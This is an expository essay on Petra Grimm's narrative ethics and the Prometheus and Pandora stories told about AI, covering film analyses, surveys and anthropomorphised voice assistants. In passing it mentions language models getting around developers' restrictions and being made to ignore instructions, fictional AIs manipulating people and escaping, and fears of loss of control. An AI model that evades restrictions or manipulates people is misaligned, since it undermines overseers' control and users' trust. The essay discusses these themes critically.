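# Petra Grimm's narrative ethics and the stories told about artificial intelligence

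## What is narrative ethics, and how does Petra Grimm analyse a story?

Narrative ethics is the study of how stories and moral values are related. Scholars in philosophy, theology, literary criticism and media research practise it, on anything from novels to news reports and advertisements. Some ask what values a story conveys, while others ask whether telling or reading stories makes someone a better person. Petra Grimm, a German media scholar, has developed a version for digital technology and uses it to examine the stories people tell about artificial intelligence.

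Grimm studied film before she turned to ethics. She took her doctorate in Munich in 1994 in film narratology (narratology is the systematic study of how stories are built), and she also studied television commercials early in her career. According to the biographical note to Grimm (2019), in *From individuality to community in a digital world*, she spent four years at the broadcasting authority in Kiel, where she headed programme supervision and media research. She has been a professor at the Hochschule der Medien, a media university in Stuttgart, since 1998 and has led its Institute for Digital Ethics since 2014. She teaches media ethics and narrative media research, according to *Petra Grimm*, a profile by the publisher Steiner Verlag.

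### Stories and values

A narrative here means a story, or a recurring story pattern, that orders events and conveys values. In *Narrative Medienforschung*, a textbook on narrative media research, Müller and Grimm (2016) count any media product as narrative if it recounts an event in the widest sense. They argue that stories build a model of the world and a system of values, as much through the way they are told as through the words and images on the surface. They quote the literary scholar Vera Nünning, who adds that narratives suggest reasons even when the narrator gives none. For example, someone who hears that a careless clerk lost her job and a careful one kept his will take the story as advice to be careful, though nobody says so.

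In *Ethics by Design* (Mönig, Grimm and colleagues, 2025), Grimm cites a 1971 analysis by Rüdiger Lautmann that found 180 definitions of "value" in the specialist literature. Philosophers use the word both for good things and for the standard by which people judge things good. In *Digitale Ethik*, a 2019 introduction, Grimm and her co-editors Tobias Keber and Oliver Zöllner define values as ideas or ideals about which actions and attitudes are desirable for living together well. Values in this sense guide action, shape perception and supply motives. In an example from Grimm (2018) about everyday digital devices, the value of informational self-determination is at stake when users neither know nor can influence what happens to their data.

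The 2019 editors understand narrative ethics as analysing narratives and reflecting on their ethical implications. Grimm names four predecessors across her writings. Martha Nussbaum argued that novels examine moral conflict better than analytic philosophy does. Phelan (2013), in *Narrative Ethics*, summarises her reasons: novels show particular people in concrete dilemmas and draw on the cognitive power of emotion. Richard Rorty held that novels and reportage do more than theory to make readers notice the suffering of strangers. Dietmar Mieth, a Catholic theologian, established the term in Germany and treated stories as models of moral experience. Grimm takes from Alasdair MacIntyre the claim that humans are "essentially storytelling animals", who understand their actions as parts of a story.

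MacIntyre's thesis is the most open to objection of these. The philosopher Galen Strawson replied that he and many other people do not experience their lives as narratives, and that life stories often distort the past. His objection also applies to Müller and Grimm, who hold that people form an identity only through awareness of the stories that make up their biography. It hardly affects the analysis of films or political speeches, which needs only the weaker premise that such stories carry values.

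### Two branches

One of the lecture slides in *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Grimm, 2024) lists an analytic and a didactic branch of narrative ethics under the heading of an ethics of *homo narrans*, the storytelling human. The slide gives only the labels, but the 2019 paperback had already described both kinds of work.

In the analytic branch, the researcher takes an existing story and reconstructs its world, its characters' perspective, its plot, and the values and norms that hold in it. The researcher then relates these to ethical questions in society. The story does not have to be fiction. In *Werte, Ängste, Hoffnungen*, Grimm, Müller and Trost (2021) analysed the stories people told, in individual and group conversations, about digital technology in their own lives. They identified conflicts of value such as convenience against privacy and effectiveness against self-determination.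 Researchers can analyse news in the same way. In *Journalismus aus erzähltheoretischer Perspektive*, Renner argues that even the inverted pyramid, the news format that puts the most important fact first, is a way of narrating, and that journalists construct their stories from real events and the ideologies of their societies.

In the didactic branch, the ethicist writes the story. A scenario or dilemma can reveal problems nobody had considered at the start, and it appeals to emotion and everyday experience, which makes it useful in teaching and technology design. In a small example from Grimm's 2019 essay, a friend wears a fitness wristband that ranks his daily steps against other users'. The band does not count his cycling, so he straps it to his thigh when he rides. Grimm uses this to discuss the pull of constant comparison, then asks whether a health system can still rest on solidarity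 if everyone must measure and improve themselves.

### The tools of the analysis

Müller and Grimm's chapter on story analysis begins with the order of a story's world, and its tools belong to a structuralist tradition that goes back to the Soviet literary scholar Juri Lotman. Lotman divides a narrative world into fields with opposed properties, such as village and city or the living and the dead. Most characters stay in their own field, and an event occurs when a character crosses a boundary that is supposed to be closed under that world's order.

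The journalism scholar Karl N. Renner made this idea more precise. The analyst writes down the general rules that hold in the story's world, called "order sentences", such as "no living person enters the realm of the dead". An event is a state of affairs that contradicts one of these sentences. Renner's consistency principle says that the contradiction cannot last, so either the character goes back or changes to fit the new field, or the order itself changes. His extreme-point rule adds that a character who has entered a field tends to move to the place where its defining property is strongest, and that the plot turns or stops there.

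Narratologists commonly use Algirdas Julien Greimas's scheme to classify characters by function. A subject seeks an object, a helper assists and an opponent obstructs. An institution, a machine or a storm can fill any of these roles. The analyst identifies the story's values by considering together what the subject seeks, who or what stands in the way, whose point of view the audience shares, and whether the ending restores the old order or approves the breach.

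According to Müller and Grimm, only the message itself is directly accessible in any act of communication. Finding out what the sender intended or what the receiver understood takes further evidence, such as interviews or surveys. Their example is Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which many readers apparently took as sanctioning suicide, although Müller and Grimm conclude that the text judges it negatively. So a correct account of the values in a story is not evidence of what its audience came to believe.

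The same tools can be applied to whole bodies of stories. When many narratives share contents or patterns, Müller and Grimm call the general pattern a cultural metanarrative. The analyst reconstructs it from individual stories, and it helps to explain how a culture thinks. Their worked example is the discourse of Pegida, a German anti-Islam protest movement. They also refer to the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who used "grand narratives" to mean the sweeping stories by which modern societies justified their knowledge and institutions. Müller and Grimm's term is more modest and applies more widely. It covers, for instance, the Prometheus and Pandora narratives, Grimm's names for stories of AI as progress and as a source of harm.

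The term's scope also varies somewhat. Grimm and Zöllner describe digitalisation and democracy as merging into a single meta-story that contains three narratives, in which digitalisation endangers, promotes or violates democracy. Grimm's 2024 slides map ten metanarratives about AI alone. The analyst decides how general a pattern must be to count as a metanarrative, and choosing different stories or a different level of generality could produce a different map.

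### A self-driving car, a model and a Nobel laureate

The 2019 paperback contains a short story that the editors use to provoke reflection and then analyse, so it belongs to both branches. On a Monday in spring 2025, a self-driving car is travelling along a city street between parked cars. A young, stylishly dressed woman on her way to a modelling audition flings open her car door and gets out. Across the street, an elderly Nobel laureate, deep in thought, is about to cross. The car's brakes fail. It can swerve and hit the laureate, or stay on course and run over the woman. A pedestrian describes what happened next in a YouTube video the following day, but the text breaks off before giving that account.

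The story adapts the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone must decide which track a runaway vehicle takes when people will die on either. In Lotman's and Renner's terms, the story's world has a roadway for vehicles and a safe zone for people, with an unspoken rule, or order sentence, that cars stop for anyone who steps from the safe zone into the roadway. Two people make that ordinary crossing at once. The brake failure is the event proper, because it contradicts the order sentence. The consistency principle would require a resolution, but the writers withhold it, so readers have to supply the verdict themselves. The story is told from the point of view of a bystander with a camera and an audience, and neither victim gets a voice.

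All the values in the story are implicit. In the editors' reading, the model embodies youth and beauty and the laureate embodies science, so choosing between the two people means choosing between values. Health and life are also at stake, because one of the two will lose them. The pairing gives beauty to a young woman and learning to an old man, a stereotype that this kind of analysis is well suited to detect. The text never states that both have an equal right to live. A narrator could have made the values explicit by asking the moral questions directly, and the story would then have been closer to a lesson.

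The story shows no one who is responsible for the outcome. In Greimas's terms, the car is the nearest thing to a subject, since it alone can still act, and the brakes are a helper that fails. But the editors point out that the car cannot take responsibility, because it is a thing and not a thinking human being. Responsibility lies, if anywhere, with the programmer or the company that commissioned the vehicle, and neither appears in the story. This omission is useful to look for in any story about an autonomous machine.

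The editors give only a brief reason, which needs expanding. To be responsible, one must be able to grasp reasons, to have acted otherwise because of them, and to answer to others for what one did. A car that computes a trajectory does none of this. It is less certain whether the programmer can bear all the responsibility. In her chapter in Mönig and colleagues, Grimm reports the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's view that complex systems make it almost impossible to assign responsibility to an individual agent, and that ethics should look instead at how a system came to be designed and what options its designers created.

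### Where do the standards come from?

The 2019 editors write that narratives are a means of reflecting on morality but cannot themselves be a theory that does so. In her 2024 slides, Grimm defines ethics as a "reflection theory of morality". Grimm, Trost and Zöllner (2024) use the same definition for digital ethics in *Digitale Ethik*, a handbook published by Nomos, and say that digital ethics must justify why something is good or bad. By these definitions, analysing a story is preparation for an ethical judgement, and the justification has to come from elsewhere. Grimm wrote the handbook's chapter on narrative ethics, which the handbook's editors class as an extended approach, alongside classical moral theories such as deontology, the ethics of duty.

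Literary scholars have met the same difficulty. Phelan divides their work into four areas. The ethics of the told concerns what characters do to one another, and the ethics of the telling concerns the narrator's techniques and the values they imply. The ethics of writing concerns what real authors owe to their material and their public, and the ethics of reading concerns what audiences owe to a story and how it affects them. Grimm's analytic branch covers the told and the telling. Her didactic branch is a practice of writing in the hope that audiences will read the work in a certain way, and whether they do is an empirical question.

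Phelan also distinguishes two ways of judging a narrative. A critic can work from the outside in, by applying some thinker's ethics to it, or from the inside out, by uncovering the values it relies on. A critic who works from the inside out can still find fault. Late in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck goes along with a prank that dehumanises Jim, the enslaved man whose humanity he has come to respect, and Phelan faults Mark Twain for it because the episode undermines what the novel has built up. But consistency is a weak test, because a propaganda film can also be consistent with its own values throughout.

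Grimm accepts that the standard must come from outside the story. In the 2019 essay she notes that far-right groups show solidarity too, and concludes that solidarity is not a value in itself and its goal needs an ethical foundation. The editors likewise bring a principle from the human rights tradition to the story of the car. They judge that if every human being has an individual right to life, no ranking of the possible victims is ethically or legally beyond doubt. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a firmer rule in 2017, that software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex. This rule excludes the comparison that the model and the laureate suggest. According to the government's response, printed by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might still be defensible under narrow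 conditions.

Grimm's chapter in Mönig and colleagues lists ten values for technology more widely, including human dignity, autonomy, privacy, freedom, transparency and justice. She compiled the list from ethical guidelines, the 2019 report of the German government's Data Ethics Commission and her own earlier work. Endorsement by many institutions is some evidence for a value but does not justify it, since committees copy from one another and can overlook the same things. In *KoFFI-Code*, their guidelines for automated driving, Grimm and Mönig discuss the criterion that a list of standards must not be arbitrary and must plausibly justify preferring some values to others. They also address the worry that ethics might displace basic rights, answering in part that human rights themselves have an ethical basis.

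Human rights are probably the firmest basis available to her. The 2019 editors accept that values vary with culture, period and social milieu, but they treat the Universal Declaration of 1948 as an agreement between states on generally valid ones. Beyond human rights, Grimm's institute combines narratology with duty-based, consequentialist and virtue ethics, which do not always lead to the same conclusion. A consequentialist might count the discoveries the laureate could still make, while a deontologist would refuse to, and analysing the story cannot settle which of them is right.

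## Which stories about AI does Grimm identify, and do they shape what people think?

Grimm has named stories about digital technology after figures from Greek myth since at least 2018, but one of the names has changed meaning. In *Grundlagen für eine digitale Wertekultur*, Grimm (2018) describes two opposed stories about digitalisation, the Hermes and Pandora narratives, and proposes a third, the Prometheus narrative. She treats AI there as one part of digitalisation, alongside algorithms and big data. Grimm repeated the scheme in English in 2019.

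### From three figures to two

In the Hermes narrative, named after the god of merchants and communication, a country must digitalise for the sake of progress or fall behind its competitors. Grimm objects that the purpose of the innovation remains unclear. She also thinks the story reflects the spread of business values, such as efficiency and quantification, into areas that used to follow other values. Her example is education, where quality management and a focus on grades and key figures push aside what can't be measured.

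In the Pandora narrative, digitalisation is a threat that brings overload, dependence on technology, unemployment and resignation about privacy. Grimm considers only some of these fears justified. She advises caution about Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast that automation threatened 47 per cent of jobs in the United States. But she expects companies to cut jobs that consist of standardised tasks, and cites the insurer Allianz, which attributed a plan to cut 700 posts to automation.

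Grimm found stories of Hermes and Pandora already in circulation, and she wanted people to start telling one about Prometheus. Prometheus defied the gods to bring humans fire, and in Aeschylus's play he also gives them numbers and writing. For Grimm, his gift stands for what AI and other digital technology could do about problems such as poverty and disease, provided that the aim is to improve people's lives without sacrificing rights such as autonomy and privacy. His defiance stands for resistance to companies that control data, and she names Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

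Five years later, Grimm no longer included Hermes. Her slides for a 2023 lecture, *Generative KI aus Sicht der Digitalen Ethik*, sort stories about ChatGPT into two columns. Under Prometheus she lists the extension of human abilities, fast automated text production, savings in the programming industry, more efficient business models and "all-round authorship". Under Pandora's box she lists loss of control, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, lost jobs, savings in labour, disinformation and lack of transparency, the growing power of technology companies, and a reversal of roles.

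The new scheme is easier to apply, because the analyst only has to decide whether a story presents AI as a benefit or a harm. However, it loses the distinction between progress for profit and progress for people, which the 2018 essay depended on. More efficient business models would have belonged to the Hermes story in 2018, but are now grouped with the extension of human abilities. The Prometheus story no longer includes resistance to the technology companies, and their power is now one of the harms in the Pandora story. Grimm also now recommends a "golden digital middle way" between the Prometheus and Pandora stories, whereas in 2018 she recommended the Prometheus story.

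The two columns of 2023 also overlap. What an employer describes as savings in programming can be the same event that a dismissed programmer describes as the loss of a job. Prometheus and Pandora are therefore labels for ways of telling an event, and both can apply to the same one. The two figures are also connected in Hesiod's version of the myth, where Zeus sends Pandora to punish humans for Prometheus's theft of fire.

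### The map of 2024

In March 2024 Grimm presented a larger map to a German society for clinical hypnosis. It pairs each of ten metanarratives about AI with a kind of transformation. The same map appears in an undated slide deck by Grimm, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung*. The slides contain only labels, so the last column of the table gives illustrations rather than her definitions.

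| Group | Story | Transformation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Effectiveness | Economic | AI does existing work faster and more cheaply, as when an insurer automates its claims handling. |
| Prometheus | Extension and optimisation | Evolutionary | AI adds to what people can do, as when someone who cannot program builds an app with a chatbot. |
| Prometheus | Epicurean | Individual | AI makes life more pleasant, as when a household robot does the chores. |
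| Prometheus | Healing | Conservative | AI preserves or restores health, as when software finds a tumour early. |
| Prometheus | Transhumanism | Fundamental | Technology takes humans beyond their biology, as when someone transfers a mind to a computer. |
| Pandora | Loss of control and autonomy | Individual | Machines decide for their users, as when a coffee machine refuses to serve caffeine. |
| Pandora | Surveillance | Fundamental | Those in power can watch everyone, as when a state tracks its citizens by their faces. |
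| Pandora | Destabilisation | Fundamental | AI undermines trust and politics, as when fake videos circulate before an election. |
| Pandora | Job loss | Economic | AI replaces workers, as when a call centre switches to chatbots. |
| Pandora | War | Fundamental | AI changes how armies fight, as when software selects targets. |

Three of the five Pandora stories involve a fundamental transformation, compared with one of the five Prometheus stories. So the hopes on this map are mostly for improvements to life as it is, while the fears are mostly about society as a whole.

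Loss of control is an exception, since Grimm classes it as an individual matter. The coffee machine in the table, which comes from her 2018 essay, fits this reading because only its owner's autonomy is at stake. The owner, Max, has high blood pressure, and his espresso machine gets this information from his health app. It could refuse him caffeine, which Grimm calls paternalistic, or inform him and leave the choice to him.

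AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" more broadly, to mean that humans in general can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. The sorcerer's apprentice on the 2023 slide was closer to this meaning. In Goethe's ballad, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he has forgotten the word that stops it. The image is missing from the 2024 map, and neither version has an entry for human extinction.

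Grimm knew of the debate. *Medien*, her introduction with Pechlaner and Zöllner to a collection published shortly before the lecture, summarises a chapter by Marina Moreno, Adriano Mannino and Nikil Mukerji on crises that AI could cause. The chapter covers superintelligence and what would happen if billions of superhumanly capable models worked on scientific problems, including how to improve themselves. A map of stories about AI should include extinction, whether or not it is likely, because the story circulates widely. An analyst using Grimm's map would have to file the extinction story under war or under an individual's loss of autonomy, and neither fits well.

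### Seventy-one films

The most extensive application of Müller and Grimm's concept of the metanarrative to AI is Hammele's doctoral dissertation at the University of Passau, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*. Hammele analysed 71 feature films made between 1970 and 2020, all of which show an AI as an active character in a near future on Earth. He used Lotman's boundaries, Renner's order sentences and extreme-point rule, and Greimas's character roles.

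According to the data engineering professor Kurpicz-Briki in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Hammele also used a narrow definition of AI when selecting films and left out documentaries, cyborgs and robotic beings from alien planets. The films had to come from Europe, the United States, Canada or Australia.

Hammele sorts them into three patterns. In the threat narrative, an AI endangers a whole society (15 films) or individuals (14). In the liberation narrative, humans want to imprison, reprogram or destroy an AI, which tries to get free. The AI resembles an adult in 11 of these films and a child or adolescent in 10. The relationship narrative covers romances (13), friendships (4) and parent-child relationships (3). The romances and parent-child relationships eventually fail. The friendships begin with the human rejecting the AI and succeed once the two have a joint mission. These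 figures come from Kurpicz-Briki and add up to 70, one short of Hammele's total.

The patterns changed over the fifty years. The book version, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film* (2024), traces threat stories from 1970 and the other two patterns from 1980. The dangerous machines of the 1970s to 1990s were mostly strong or hard to destroy, while those of the 2010s relied more on cunning, manipulation and networks. Films of this kind became more common from 2010 and increasingly mixed the patterns. Hammele takes this mixing as a sign that cultural patterns of thought are changing too.

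Hammele's results fit Grimm's two columns only in part. The threat films are plainly Pandora narratives. But in the liberation films, almost a third of the total, humans harm the AI, and Grimm's columns cover only what AI does for or to humans. None of Hammele's patterns matches the effectiveness or healing stories either, probably because a film needs a conflict, and software that settles insurance claims quickly does not provide one. In Renner's terms, it breaks no order sentence. Stories of that kind suit advertising and politics better.

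Kurpicz-Briki points out that people in other regions may see robots very differently, so the three patterns may not hold for Japanese or Indian films. The selection rules also exclude R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which is set in a distant galaxy, and KITT, the talking car from *Knight Rider*, which is a television series. Both were among the best-known fictional AIs, along with the Terminator, in a representative German survey from 2019 reported in Hermann's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021).

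### Drama or forecast?

Hammele found that the AI in these films almost always stands for something else. Isabella Hermann objects for this reason to reading science fiction as a statement about technology. A drama for a human audience needs an enemy, a victim or a hero, so filmmakers give machines wills and feelings, whatever engineers can build. In *Ex Machina* (2015), the robot Ava charms a young programmer and escapes from her maker, and the film only works if the audience stops thinking of her as a robot. Hermann reads it as a film about sexism. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can stand for organisations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws.

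On this view, people who treat such films as forecasts overestimate the technology and look for danger in the wrong place. Hermann sees the real risks in how governments and companies use AI to score, manipulate and monitor people. The objection applies more to Grimm's categories of stories than to her method. Classifying *Ex Machina* as a story about loss of control captures what the machine does but misses what the film is about. A full analysis of its characters and values would probably find the sexism.

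The best reply is that viewers may take from a film something its maker did not intend. They may come away from *2001* with beliefs about computers even if HAL is a metaphor for bureaucracy. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, whose work Hermann discusses, hold that stories about intelligent machines can influence developers, policymakers and public acceptance. Hermann, who warns that literal readings do damage, must also assume that people make them. In support, Hermann quotes a House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2018 that a non-specialist "would be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot", but this was the committee's impression of the public rather than a measurement.

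A film can be a metaphor and still describe a real possibility. Hermann concedes that an AI trained on large amounts of human social interaction might manipulate people, which is the premise of *Ex Machina*. In 2021 Hermann still dismissed the idea that a machine might do so for its own ends. Developers now routinely test their models for deception and manipulation.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) examines twelve common narratives about real AI systems rather than fictional ones, including the claims that AI is autonomous, that it is neutral, that it can predict behaviour and that it will cause mass unemployment. For each, Rehak asks what it assumes, whether research supports the assumption, and what its political consequences are. Predictive policing, for example, was based on the idea that software could forecast crime by location, much as one might forecast earthquakes. But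 societies do not follow fixed laws, and some programs were right in fewer than one per cent of cases.

Grimm sorts stories by whether AI helps or harms, while Rehak examines an assumption that hopeful and fearful stories often share, that AI itself is the one acting. Stories in which AI heals patients or takes jobs leave out the organisations that build, buy and deploy it. One of Rehak's twelve targets is the portrayal of AI as either utopia or dystopia, which is close to the division Grimm uses in her 2024 map. Rehak would prefer stories in which AI is a tool that people direct and society governs. Grimm's original Prometheus, with its resistance to the data companies, would have largely fit that preference.

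Some of Rehak's technical claims are out of date. Rehak classes every existing system, including large language models, as specific to one domain, and treats those models as systems that statistically recombine text. But the same general-purpose models now write software, operate computers and prove new theorems. Rehak's argument about responsibility does not depend on those claims, because a company that deploys a capable system still chose to deploy it.

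### Evidence from audiences

Rehak writes that narratives eventually affect how people design, use and regulate AI, but cites earlier scholarship for this and does not test it. A direct test would randomly assign people to different stories, or to none, and compare their attitudes afterwards, ideally again some weeks later. Interviews and surveys can show whether people's views resemble the stories in circulation, but cannot separate a story's effect from other influences.

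The institute's own evidence comes from the interview study *Werte, Ängste, Hoffnungen*. Grimm and colleagues interviewed people individually from four social milieus: career-minded professionals, liberal academics, the established middle class and traditional workers. They also held five group conversations, with people from a rural area, media students, pupils in the upper years of a *Gymnasium* (an academic secondary school), students at a commercial college, and people in the skilled trades. The study covered digitalisation in general and appeared as a book in 2021, before ChatGPT.

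The clearest contrast in the results is between work and private life, as shown in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's graphic *Wie Digitalisierung im beruflichen Alltag und der privaten Lebenswelt wahrgenommen wird* (2024), which is based on the study. At work, digital technology appeared useful and effective, lightened people's load and gave them freedom. In private life it appeared unnecessary, impersonal and hard to control, and it caused stress and dependence. In Grimm's later terms, the first is an effectiveness story and the second a Pandora story.

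Other accounts are harder to place on her map. Some described a loss of beauty or human contact. Others described a gain in individuality and freedom, with examples comparing life in Germany and Afghanistan. To the researchers' surprise, many respondents of all ages were nostalgic for the analogue past. They found its everyday habits outdated or bizarre, but also beautiful.

These conversations show which stories people tell, but not where the stories came from. Many of the examples are personal, such as an employer introducing electronic files or digital time recording, or a family arguing over phones at the table. Such experiences could explain the attitudes even if films and politicians had no influence. But stories already in circulation may have influenced which experiences people noticed and how they described them. The study is also small and qualitative, so it cannot establish how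 common each view is.

Surveys give some idea of what people think, and the answers do not fit neatly into the Prometheus and Pandora stories. In late 2016 the polling institute dimap (2018) asked 1,001 residents of Baden-Württemberg whether they associated digitalisation more with hopes or with worries. Of these, 34 per cent said hopes, 32 per cent said worries, and 33 per cent volunteered that it was neither, or both, or that it depended.

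Stories about what the public feels can also be wrong. The interview study *Lust auf Zukunft?* addressed the common claim that Germans suffer from a new "German Angst" about digital change. Its interviewees were struggling to build a good future for themselves and were not paralysed by fear.

Some worries about digitalisation also eased between 2018 and 2024, even though ChatGPT and a wave of alarming stories about AI arrived in those years. A simple account of story effects would not predict this. According to forsa's *Digitalisierung und Nachhaltigkeit* (2024), the share of respondents who associated digitalisation with a loss of privacy fell by 18 percentage points, and the share who associated it with manipulation fell by 15. The share who associated it with disinformation rose by 4 points. People may have got used to the technology, and the survey figures don't show which stories the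 respondents had heard.

Fear does not necessarily keep people from using AI either. The SINUS-Institut, a German social research company, reports that 83 per cent of the population use AI applications and that 74 per cent see considerable risks to data protection and security. If both figures describe the same people, at least 57 per cent use AI and see these risks. The company also finds that social milieus interpret AI differently, so one story is unlikely to affect them all in the same way.

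Grimm's 2018 essay explains users' resignation largely without reference to stories. She cites a 2015 survey that classed half of internet users as resigned, meaning that they accept terms and conditions despite feeling uneasy. Grimm attributes this to the way the services work, since users can refuse only by leaving and would then lose contacts, recognition and convenience. A year later she wrote that the Pandora narrative often resonates with people's resignation. If so, the resignation may come first and attract people to the story.

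## Is it wrong to present AI and voice assistants as human?

Anthropomorphising means attributing human traits such as understanding, feeling or intention to something that is not human, as users do with AI, or designing it to invite this, as companies do. In her 2023 lecture Grimm asked why people humanise AI, and listed some of the words they use for it: "learning", "understanding", "deciding", "perceiving" and, for ChatGPT, "hallucinations". On a later slide she asked whether we should counter this tendency. She gave no answer there, but much of the case for countering it rests on how she thinks AI differs from a human being.

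### Grimm's contrast between human and machine

Grimm's 2023 and 2024 slides use almost the same words to compare humans and AI. The first two columns of the table give her entries, and the third sorts them by kind of claim.

| Human | AI | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "Intelligence" as information processing | Definition |
| Consciousness | No consciousness | Inner life |
| Emotions, empathy | Processes and simulates emotions | Inner life |
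| Free will | No free will | Metaphysics |
| Biological body | Robot | Physical make-up |
| Human learning | Machine "learning" | Process |
| Generalist | Specialist (2023 only) | Capability |
| Can break rules and act illogically | Follows rules | Capability |
| Applies moral principles to itself | Follows moral rules | Partly capability |
| Conscience | No conscience | Inner life |
| Autonomy | "Autonomous" self-control | Partly capability |

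Grimm quotes the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs before drawing the contrast in her 2024 slides. Fuchs ties intelligence in the proper sense to insight, overview and self-awareness, or understanding what one is doing. He describes life as self-organisation, as opposed to manufacture and programming, and considers life as experience a precondition of intelligence. On this view no manufactured system can be intelligent, however well it performs, so no test result could refute the view. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems could agree with Fuchs about everything a machine does and still reject his conclusion. The disputed premise is that only living things can have experiences.

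The German Ethics Council wrote in 2023 that software far surpasses human abilities in many fields but has no analogue of human intelligence. Grimm, Trost and Zöllner quote the council in *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt*, their introduction to the 2026 volume *Mensch – Maschine revisited*.

The capability rows are the most outdated. The specialist row, which is missing from the 2024 slide, is plainly wrong for the general-purpose models of late 2026. The row on rules fits conventional software better than language models, which sometimes get around their developers' restrictions, and users can get them to ignore instructions. AI agents also work for hours without supervision, but this does not show that they are autonomous in the philosophical sense, which means acting on principles one has adopted for oneself.

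One slide from 2023 consists of the sentence "KI kann keine Ethik" (AI can't do ethics). A current model can set out the duty-based and consequentialist cases about the self-driving car, and can criticise its own earlier answer. This does not show whether it holds itself to a principle as a person with a conscience does. The rows on consciousness, feeling and conscience all raise questions of this kind, which better performance does not settle. Free will is a weak point of contrast because philosophers disagree about whether humans have it.

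### Trust or reliance?

In her 2024 slides, Grimm distinguishes four things people trust: other people, systems and organisations, symbols such as money or brands, and technology such as cars, aircraft and AI. She then asks whether people trust technology or rely on it (*Verlässlichkeit*). She doesn't explain the difference in the slides, but philosophers commonly distinguish the two by what people expect. Someone who trusts a friend expects goodwill and feels betrayed if the friend lets them down, whereas someone who relies on a lift expects it to work. If it gets stuck, they may be angry with the operator but not with the lift.

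If Grimm's contrast is right, a chatbot has no goodwill to offer, so it makes sense to judge it by how often it is accurate on the subject at hand. Users of a voice assistant also have to trust the company that receives the recordings, which falls under Grimm's category of organisations. A human persona can blur the difference between trusting the assistant and trusting the company, because users warm to a character while the company receives their data.

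Grimm's 2018 essay illustrates the privacy risks. Max, the owner of the coffee machine, orders a Hello Barbie for his daughter through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The doll, made by Mattel, has a microphone, a loudspeaker and an internet connection. Its software saves the child's answers in the cloud, where her parents can retrieve them and the manufacturer can analyse them for product development and advertising. The cryptologist Matt Jakubowski gained access to account IDs, audio files and the microphone. Grimm also reports that Amazon reserves extensive rights over the data Alexa collects, and that the device records family members and guests, who never bought it.

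Her objection would also apply to a device with no personality. In the same essay she describes fitness apps, nearly all of which sent data to third parties, though they had no human persona. A talking doll can collect different information, because a child may tell it secrets that she would never type into a form. Horstmann (2024) warns that data from voice assistants can give third parties deep insight into people's habits, attitudes and relationships.

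In *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective* (2026), the ethicist Jessica Heesen links these risks directly to human likeness. She argues that imitation draws people into very personal communication, for example with a romantic companion or an avatar of someone who has died. Companies have a commercial interest in prolonging such conversations, and can do so by making them more emotional. The argument is plausible, but Heesen offers no measurements of how much more people disclose to a human-like system.

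### How advertisers turn an assistant into a person

In *Alexa, optimier mich!*, the media scholars Hennig and Hauptmann (2019) analysed commercials for Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Samsung's Bixby. All four assistants set appointments, play music and look things up, so their practical value hardly differs. Advertisers therefore have to add what the cultural theorist Wolfgang Ullrich calls a "fiction value", the meaning a product gains from the way it is staged.

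Each company tells a different story about its assistant. Apple presents Siri as making energetic people more efficient. In an early commercial, a man arranges appointments while jogging, and women at home plan weekend trips and ask for recipes. Amazon shows Alexa bringing a family together. When the parcel arrives, someone asks "Is it for me?" and hears that it is for everyone. The father explains how the device works, and later a family member says that it has become part of the family. Hennig and Hauptmann think this story helps build trust in an opaque recording device that can also be used to order from Amazon. Samsung presents Bixby as fun. In its commercial, a small girl who is told to clean up her crumbs before watching television sends the robot vacuum cleaner to do it.

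The Cortana commercial, "Your Assistant for Life", has the most developed plot. It follows a man's career and love life over an unspecified period:

1. He asks Cortana when he is meeting his investors, and later tells it to remind him of an anniversary on 6 June. In the terms of story analysis, he is the subject and Cortana the helper.
2. The camera looks down on the screens and up at the man whenever he uses Cortana, which places him above the machine throughout.
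3. His laptop looks neutral at first. As he makes more requests, his girlfriend's name keeps appearing on it, until her photograph fills the screen.
4. The woman then appears in person and the couple get engaged. He asks Cortana to remind him of this date too, and his fiancée smiles indulgently.

Hennig and Hauptmann conclude that the commercial treats Cortana and the future wife as equivalents, because both make up for the man's shortcomings and he rehearses a traditional marriage in his dealings with the assistant. They also see a double meaning in the slogan, which could describe a wife as a lifelong assistant. The camera angles and the takeover of the screen support their reading well. The slogan is weaker evidence, because "for life" is a common advertising phrase. The fiancée's smile could equally be a joke about a man who needs software to remember his own engagement.

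Hennig and Hauptmann find that advertisers humanise the assistant in the commercials and keep it in a subordinate, usually feminine role. They suggest that this is because films about AI often end with the machine breaking free, and companies have to avoid that association if they want people to put a microphone in their living rooms. Developers also assume from user studies that people respond better to female voices. In 2017 manufacturers changed how the assistants replied to insults and sexual advances, making them evade or object. The analysis covers a few commercials that the researchers chose themselves, and includes no evidence from viewers.

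### Metaphors and stock images

Journalists and researchers humanise AI too, often because they have no better words. *Anthropomorphisierung in der Berichterstattung über KI* (Laue, 2025), a student's literature review, traces criticism of this language back to the AI researcher Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott called such terms "wishful mnemonics", names that express what researchers hope a program will do one day.

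Some of these metaphors are more misleading than others. "Learning" is partly accurate, since a model's performance improves as training adjusts its numerical parameters, though the word can suggest a pupil who understands the lesson. "Hallucination" is worse because it implies a lapse in a mind that usually perceives correctly, while a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. The word also makes a fault in a company's product sound like an illness.

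Metaphors that make AI seem less human can also mislead. Laue's review includes the linguist Emily Bender's "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning, and the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the internet. Both metaphors are meant to keep readers from mistaking fluent text for understanding. But language models have produced proofs that nobody had written before, which a blurred copy of the internet would not contain.

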